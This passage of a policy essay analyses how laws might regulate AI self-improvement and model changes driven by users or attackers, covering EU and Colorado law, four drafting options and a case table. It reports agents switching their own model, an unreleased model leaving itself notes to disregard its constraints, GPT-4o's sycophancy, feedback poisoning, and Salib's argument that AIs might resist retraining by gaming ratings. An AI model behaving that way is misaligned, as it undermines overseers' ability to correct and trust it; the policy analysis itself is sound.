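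Colorado's definition is also narrower than the EU's because the change must be "deliberate", although the risk only has to be foreseeable. A developer that chose to retrain a screening program on recruiters' decisions made a deliberate change, even if it didn't want the bias that gradually resulted. It could still argue that nobody had deliberately changed the program. A poisoner also acts deliberately, but the law is poorly suited to anonymous attackers because its duties apply to people doing business in Colorado who develop, modify or use such systems.

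Colorado's legislature postponed the start of the law from February to 30 June 2026 and then considered proposals to replace it, so the law's definition is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to current duties.

### Liability for what a product learns

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and it treats software as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. People can claim for medically recognised damage to their psychological health, which could matter for a chatbot that encourages delusions.

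Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to continue learning after the product goes on sale. The recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This almost directly answers Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap, because the manufacturer's liability does not depend on showing that it could have foreseen the particular failure.

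Under the directive, manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence when the defect comes from software, updates or a substantial modification within their control. If a chatbot was safe at launch but learned something dangerous from its users' ratings, a developer that collected the ratings, trained on them and installed the result will find it hard to argue that the update was outside its control.

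The developer also can't reduce what it owes the injured person by blaming an attacker. A manufacturer's liability to the victim stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, though national law may let it recover money from the attacker. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a weakness in a product's cybersecurity. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, and one successful attack isn't enough to prove it. A court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, as a user might be after deliberately training the chatbot to give the dangerous advice.

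The directive transfers liability to an outsider who changes a product without the manufacturer's control. Someone who downloads an openly available model, substantially modifies it and supplies it to others counts as the manufacturer of the new version. Someone who poisons the ratings a developer trains on may want the same change, but doesn't run the update or supply the result.

Learning can also restart the period of a manufacturer's liability, which usually ends ten years after it puts a product on the market. Under the recitals, if continuous learning substantially modifies a product, it counts as a new product from the date of the change. A product first sold years ago might then come under the new directive because of what it has learned since.

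The developer's best remaining defence may be that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under the directive, this depends on what was knowable anywhere, so a company's own ignorance is not enough. Countries may also exclude the defence for some products. The defence could help the first developer hit by a new kind of poisoning, but it is unlikely to help developers attacked after researchers had published the method.

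## Writing a ban: whether it should cover changes driven by outsiders

Representative Greg Casar wants a shorter bill than the one he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in September 2026. In November he called a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement "a really important priority" for the new Congress, Del Schlangen (2026) reports in the libertarian magazine Reason. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the longer bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once, without defining it. Whoever drafts the shorter bill will have to decide what counts as recursive self-improvement, including whether changes driven by users or attackers do.

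The central clause could take at least four forms.

- A, the *self-change ban*: an AI system must not change itself.
- B, the *approval rule*: no update may go into service unless an accountable person has approved it.
- C, the *frozen-weights rule*: nobody may change a system's weights after release, whoever drives the change.
- D, the *pipeline duty*: a developer must control its update pipeline, which includes limiting outsiders' influence, testing each version and being able to reverse it.

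No published source seems to apply these wordings to the cases below, so the verdicts in the table are interpretations that could be disputed. "Yes" means the developer would break the rule. In the self-change ban, "system" means the model without the training software around it. The table assumes that a person approves each release of both the poisoned service and the service that agents rate. It also assumes that a company lets a released model edit its own weights and puts the edits straight into use, which so far is only a possibility.

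| Case | Self-change ban (A) | Approval rule (B) | Frozen-weights rule (C) | Pipeline duty (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Feedback-poisoning attack | No | No | Yes | Only if precautions were poor |
| GPT-4o update | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Composer's five-hour cycle | No | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Model that edits its own weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the tests |
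| AI agents rating their own model | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes, if the developer can't tell agents from people |

### Surprising verdicts

Tay is the usual example of users corrupting an AI system, yet Microsoft may not have broken any of the four rules. If users only dictated Tay's worst tweets, nothing stored in the system changed, so there was no update to approve, forbid or control. If the day's tweets went into a database that Tay searched for replies, the approval rule and the pipeline duty could apply, but the frozen-weights rule would not. Only Microsoft can say which happened. A lawmaker who wants to prevent another Tay should probably set the tests a company must run before it lets a chatbot post in public, because a rule about changes might not cover the problem.

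The GPT-4o update satisfies the approval rule, since people at OpenAI looked at the evidence and chose to release it. It breaks the frozen-weights rule, but so does restoring the March version, which changed the weights behind ChatGPT again. Read literally, the rule would have forced OpenAI to either keep the flattering model or shut down the service. Any workable version needs an exception for restoring earlier weights, and probably another for urgent security repairs. It also has to freeze the service and not just each named model, or a developer could rename every update and call it a new product.

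The frozen-weights rule would still miss changes that a system makes outside its weights. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports a case in which AI agents replaced the model they ran on. A different set of weights then determines an agent's behaviour, but no weights file has to change. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that left notes for itself during training. On 27 occasions, the notes contained instructions not to be subservient to people and to disregard its normal constraints. The frozen-weights rule would not cover these notes, because they are text and because the model had not yet been released. The self-change ban might cover both incidents if its definition of a system is broad enough to include the system's notes and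 its choice of model.

A poisoned model can also satisfy the approval rule. Someone can sign off on the release without knowing about the attacker's 200 ratings, and routine tests may not reveal them. The signature shows who is answerable for the release, which is useful afterwards, but it does little to stop the attack.

It is unclear whether the self-change ban covers agents rating their own model, because the model both makes the suggestion and rates it, while the developer's software calculates the new weights. The answer depends largely on the share of ratings that come from agents, since people still direct the changes if that share is one in a hundred, but the model is mostly rating itself if it is nine in ten. Developers would have to publish the share before anyone could apply the ban, and Jackson and colleagues do not give it for Composer.

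### Why outsiders' changes might belong in the ban

A bad change to a model puts its users at the same risk whether the model or other users caused it. Suppose a training program based on users' ratings produced exactly the same weights as Fan and colleagues' self-editing model. The two models would give the same answers and carry the same risks. The self-change ban would forbid the model's own edit but allow the training program's, even if nobody had tested either.

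A supporter of the self-change ban could answer that it targets the process of self-modification rather than the resulting weights. A model that can rewrite itself once can do so again, perhaps faster than people can check the changes, whereas a model that ends up with the same weights after ordinary training stays as it is until the developer trains it again. That is a good reason to treat self-editing more strictly, but it doesn't explain why an untested change from users should face no rule at all.

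An exemption for users' changes would also be easy to abuse. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes an experiment that would be a borderline case. Each AI agent was told to improve its own model using between 213 and 276 votes, which people had cast when comparing that model's answers with another model's, and any other legitimate data or methods. The agent had 72 hours, 500 hours of computing on a graphics processor and $150 to spend on other AI services. A note explained how the votes had been collected but not what people preferred, so the agent had to work that out, including whether they simply liked longer answers.

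If a company ran this loop on a product, the loop would begin with users' votes, but the agent would decide what the votes meant, what further data to use and how to train. The company could still say, correctly in one sense, that its users drove every update. If an agent had 250 votes and wrote another 100,000 training examples itself, people would have provided all the feedback but only about 0.25% of the training data. Any exemption in a law should therefore depend on who decides how feedback becomes new weights. Composer might qualify under that test, since Cursor's staff designed that process, but the arena's agents would not.

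The source of feedback can also change while the exemption stays in force. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) divides the feedback behind self-improving agents into four kinds, presented as steps towards greater autonomy: human-steered, environment-grounded (such as whether a program passes its tests), AI-facilitated, and evolving, in which the methods of judging also change. A coding product could move from the first kind to the third without any decision by its developer if customers began using agents that accept or reject suggestions for them. The exemption would then cover an AI system that trains on AI judgments, even though the company's paperwork still described users' feedback.

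### Why they might not

Opponents of covering outsiders' changes can begin with the ordinary meaning of self-improvement. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system that "proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor without human involvement". Composer's users and Cursor do these four things, not Composer itself. Calling this self-modification would stretch the term to cover nearly everything that learns.

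The last three words of the definition could create a loophole, though. Thousands of programmers are involved in every Composer update, but none of them supervises it. People were also involved in *RSI Arena*, because they voted. If any human involvement takes a system outside the definition, a developer can avoid a ban by adding a thumbs-up button. It would be better for a statute to use the phrase "without human control" and define what control requires.

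A second objection is that attackers could put a developer in breach whenever they liked. A competitor could use feedback poisoning to plant a forbidden behaviour, then report it to the regulator or threaten to report it unless the developer paid. The developer would face the penalty, and the attacker might remain anonymous. No published source seems to raise this possibility about the bills now before Congress, but it exists under any rule based only on what a model has become, regardless of who changed it.

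The four wordings differ in how easily an outsider can put a developer in breach. An attacker can't make a developer break the self-change ban by rating answers, because the model still hasn't changed itself. An attacker also can't remove the signature that the approval rule requires. Under the frozen-weights rule, an attack makes no difference, because the developer breaks the rule by installing any update, poisoned or clean. Under the pipeline duty, a developer is exposed only if its defences were poor. The danger comes mostly from rules such as the precursor clause of Casar and Sanders's bill, which forbids developing or deploying a system that displays any one of six listed traits. The clause leaves no obvious room to argue that an outsider put the trait there.

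Schlangen, writing in Reason, objects that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. But the recklessness standard gives some protection to a developer whose model attackers have secretly poisoned. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a company with sound defences and no warning would have an answer to a criminal charge. It would be in a much worse position if its staff had seen the suspicious ratings and trained the model on them anyway. Even a company with an answer to the charge could not lawfully keep running the poisoned model.

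The third objection is that a broad ban would stop ordinary product improvement. Schlangen makes a version of this argument. The first trait on the bill's list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the leading companies already have.

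The sponsors might not regard that as a mistake. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set up rules and a process for reviewing models, and someone who wants a pause will expect the law to affect existing companies. The objection is much harder to answer for the frozen-weights rule. That rule would prevent a phone keyboard from learning new slang and Tab from dropping suggestions that programmers dislike, and neither has much to do with losing control of AI. Limiting the rule to the most capable models would exempt the keyboard, but it would still stop the developers of those models from training away a fault that users had found, which would leave some people using a less safe system.

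### A defence for reasonable precautions

A lawmaker could cover changes driven by outsiders and still protect careful developers by adding a defence. A developer would not be liable for a poisoned update if it had taken the precautions a competent company would take. The developer should have to prove this, because it holds logs that the attacker's victims do not have.

The defence takes away most of the attacker's power to cause a breach. A developer might limit the ratings it accepts from each account, look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and test each version for known kinds of poisoning. If an attack succeeds anyway, the developer can show that it took these precautions. A developer that accepted unlimited ratings from anyone would have no such evidence.

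But a developer excused from punishment by the defence can still have a dangerous model in service, so users need a separate rule to protect them. The law should require a developer to withdraw or repair a poisoned model as soon as the developer learns of the problem, whether or not it was at fault. This would also thwart the blackmailer, because a developer that reported the attack and restored an earlier version would have met both obligations.

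"Reasonable" is also hard to define. If courts look to common practice, the largest companies' choices will set the standard. If a regulator writes a fixed list of precautions, attackers can read it and design around it. A short list of minimum steps, together with a duty to respond to published attacks, would largely avoid both problems. According to Stan, Khanna's planned bill would require companies to have extensive liability insurance before releasing a model. This could add some private enforcement, because an insurer that expected to pay for poisoning would have reason to ask about account limits.

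The defence doesn't help in judging GPT-4o's flattery, because no attacker was involved. In that case the pipeline duty has to apply to the developer's own choices. A regulator could reasonably find that OpenAI broke the duty by releasing the update without a test for sycophancy. OpenAI could reply that each change had looked beneficial and that it reversed the update within days. The quick reversal should reduce the penalty, but it doesn't show that the testing was adequate.

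The pipeline duty is not a ban, as people who want one may object. A developer that limits, tests and can reverse its updates could still let a model edit its own weights any number of times. This is the main reason to keep a separate ban on self-editing for systems in public use. That ban covers a model that determines its own new weights, which hardly any product now needs its model to do, and the pipeline duty covers everything that users, attackers and developers do to a model through training.

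### Security law instead of a ban

If the worry is about attackers, a government could punish them directly and leave developers alone. That would put the blame on the people who meant to do harm. It would also avoid the odd result of a company breaking the law because somebody attacked it.

Hacking laws don't fit feedback poisoning well, however, because the attacker only presses a button that anyone may press. A law against unauthorised access might not apply, although a law against deliberately damaging data or software is more likely to. Prosecutors would also have to find the attacker and prove intent, which is hard when the evidence is 200 ratings that look like those of an odd but sincere user.

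More importantly, security law does not help in the other cases. ChatGPT's users committed no offence when they rewarded flattery. The programmers who train Composer and the agents that accept its code are doing ordinary work. Laws against poisoning can deter some attackers and help developers recover their losses, but they do not remove the untested change. They work better alongside a duty on developers than as a replacement for one.

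### Approving a new version every five hours

As a compromise, the approval rule seems better suited to products with few updates than to Composer. Nobody can check each of the billions of tokens in a Composer training cycle, but a person could approve each finished version. This is easy to arrange for a product with five major updates a year. Composer's cycle can produce about 1,750 versions a year, and it is doubtful that signing off on each one would amount to a review.

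If each approval took an hour, 1,750 of them would fill roughly one person's working year. Cursor would need four or five people on shifts because the versions would arrive at all hours, which is a small cost for a company of its size. But even a conscientious reviewer may not learn much about a version in an hour.

Suppose that 1% of a model's edits contain a security flaw, and that each update raises the rate by 0.01 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.) By a common statistical rule of thumb, the number of edits that a reviewer must check from each version to have an 80% chance of noticing a difference is

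*n* ≈ 16 · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the average rate and *d* is the difference between the versions. With *p* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.0001, *n* is about 16 million. No reviewer could check that many in five hours, so every version would pass. After 100 updates, or about three weeks, the rate would have doubled to 2%. Each approval would have been reasonable on the evidence, and the model would be twice as likely to write insecure code.

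Comparing the latest version with one from three weeks earlier is far easier because the difference is a full percentage point. With an average rate of 1.5%, *n* falls to about 2,400. An approval rule for fast cycles should therefore require comparison with a fixed reference version that people have examined thoroughly, and should stop further updates once the model differs too much from it.

Cursor's experience supports this. Monitoring alerted Jackson and colleagues to Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits, presumably after several versions with the habit had passed their release tests. A check of each version can, however, find faults that appear suddenly, if it tests for the right thing.

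Time alone doesn't make a review meaningful either. OpenAI had far more than five hours to review the GPT-4o update, and expert testers had doubts, but the company still approved it. The reviewer needs the authority to stop a release even when its metrics look good. A regulator could look for signs of this authority by asking how many versions the reviewer has rejected and why. If a reviewer signed off on 1,750 versions in a year and rejected none, it is more likely that the sign-off had become a formality than that every version was excellent.

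Cursor hasn't published that number, and Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person or a program makes the final decision, or whether one account's influence has a limit. Most of the table's verdicts on Composer depend on these three facts. If software approves the versions and a person only watches for alarms, it would be more honest to say that Cursor's staff have approved a process, and to judge them on the limits they set for it.

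### Salib's argument that AI may not want to improve itself

All four wordings rest on the assumption that self-modification is likely enough to be worth a rule. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the usual reason, that being smarter helps with almost any goal, and concludes, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

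Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, disputes this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024, first posted in May 2023). The paper argues that an improved AI threatens the original for the same reason that a very capable AI threatens people: the more capable system might have different goals and be better at pursuing them. Salib uses words such as "want" and "fear" for convenience, and assumes only that the system acts as if it had goals.

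Salib's example is an AI trained to make paper clips. Because its training rewarded it for bending metal into shape, it comes to pursue bending for its own sake. It then considers training a more capable successor on the same reward. The successor might discover that casting paper clips is faster and pursue that instead. The successor would make more paper clips, which is what the reward measured, but by the first system's standard it would be a failure and a rival for metal. The first system would do better not to build it. Retraining its own weights would be no safer, since the retrained system could have the same new goal.

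Whether a system would see this depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the danger, improving itself, and ensuring that a successor keeps its goals. Salib expects them in that order, because most people can follow the argument about danger, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has worked out how to control a successor's goals. So Salib predicts that progress would level off at about human ability for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

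The argument has weak points. A system could run faster or on more processors without changing what it pursues. Salib accepts that better hardware is a relatively safe kind of improvement, though building a chip factory would be hard to hide. A system might also find software changes it could prove harmless to its goals, and the proof might be easier if those goals were simple. The argument also assumes that a system cares about keeping its present goals, and training may not produce that concern.

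Recent evidence doesn't settle the matter. Fan and colleagues' model edited its weights when people asked it to. According to Ginns and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI now leads 26% of its AI research and development, so models are working on their successors. But Salib says in a footnote that a system is not self-improving in the relevant sense if it lacks a basic model of its own goals and people use it as a tool to improve AI. If today's models are tools of that kind, they aren't counterexamples. If they have goals, their cooperation counts against the prediction, unless they can't refuse.

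That footnote matters more to the self-change ban than the prediction does. If Salib is right, capable systems will seldom try to improve themselves unprompted, so a ban that covers only unprompted changes will seldom apply. Meanwhile, companies will keep improving them by training, with help from tool-like AI that Salib calls "a serious danger". If the ban used "self-improvement" in Salib's sense, it would apply only to a model proven to have goals. The ban should cover any model that determines its own new weights, whether or not a person asked it to and whatever explains its behaviour.

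The argument also applies to systems that learn from their users, though Salib doesn't discuss this. If retraining threatens a system's goals, it does so whoever starts it, so a system that would decline to rewrite itself would have the same reason to resist an update driven by users' ratings. Salib suggests that such systems might corrupt researchers' data to slow down work on better models. A chatbot could do something similar more easily by giving the answers most likely to earn ratings that leave it as it is. There is no sign of this in Composer or ChatGPT. If it happened, the self-change ban would not apply, because the model would have prevented a change rather than made one. The developer would have to notice that its training data no longer reflected what users wanted, and of the four wordings, only the pipeline duty would require the developer to check.
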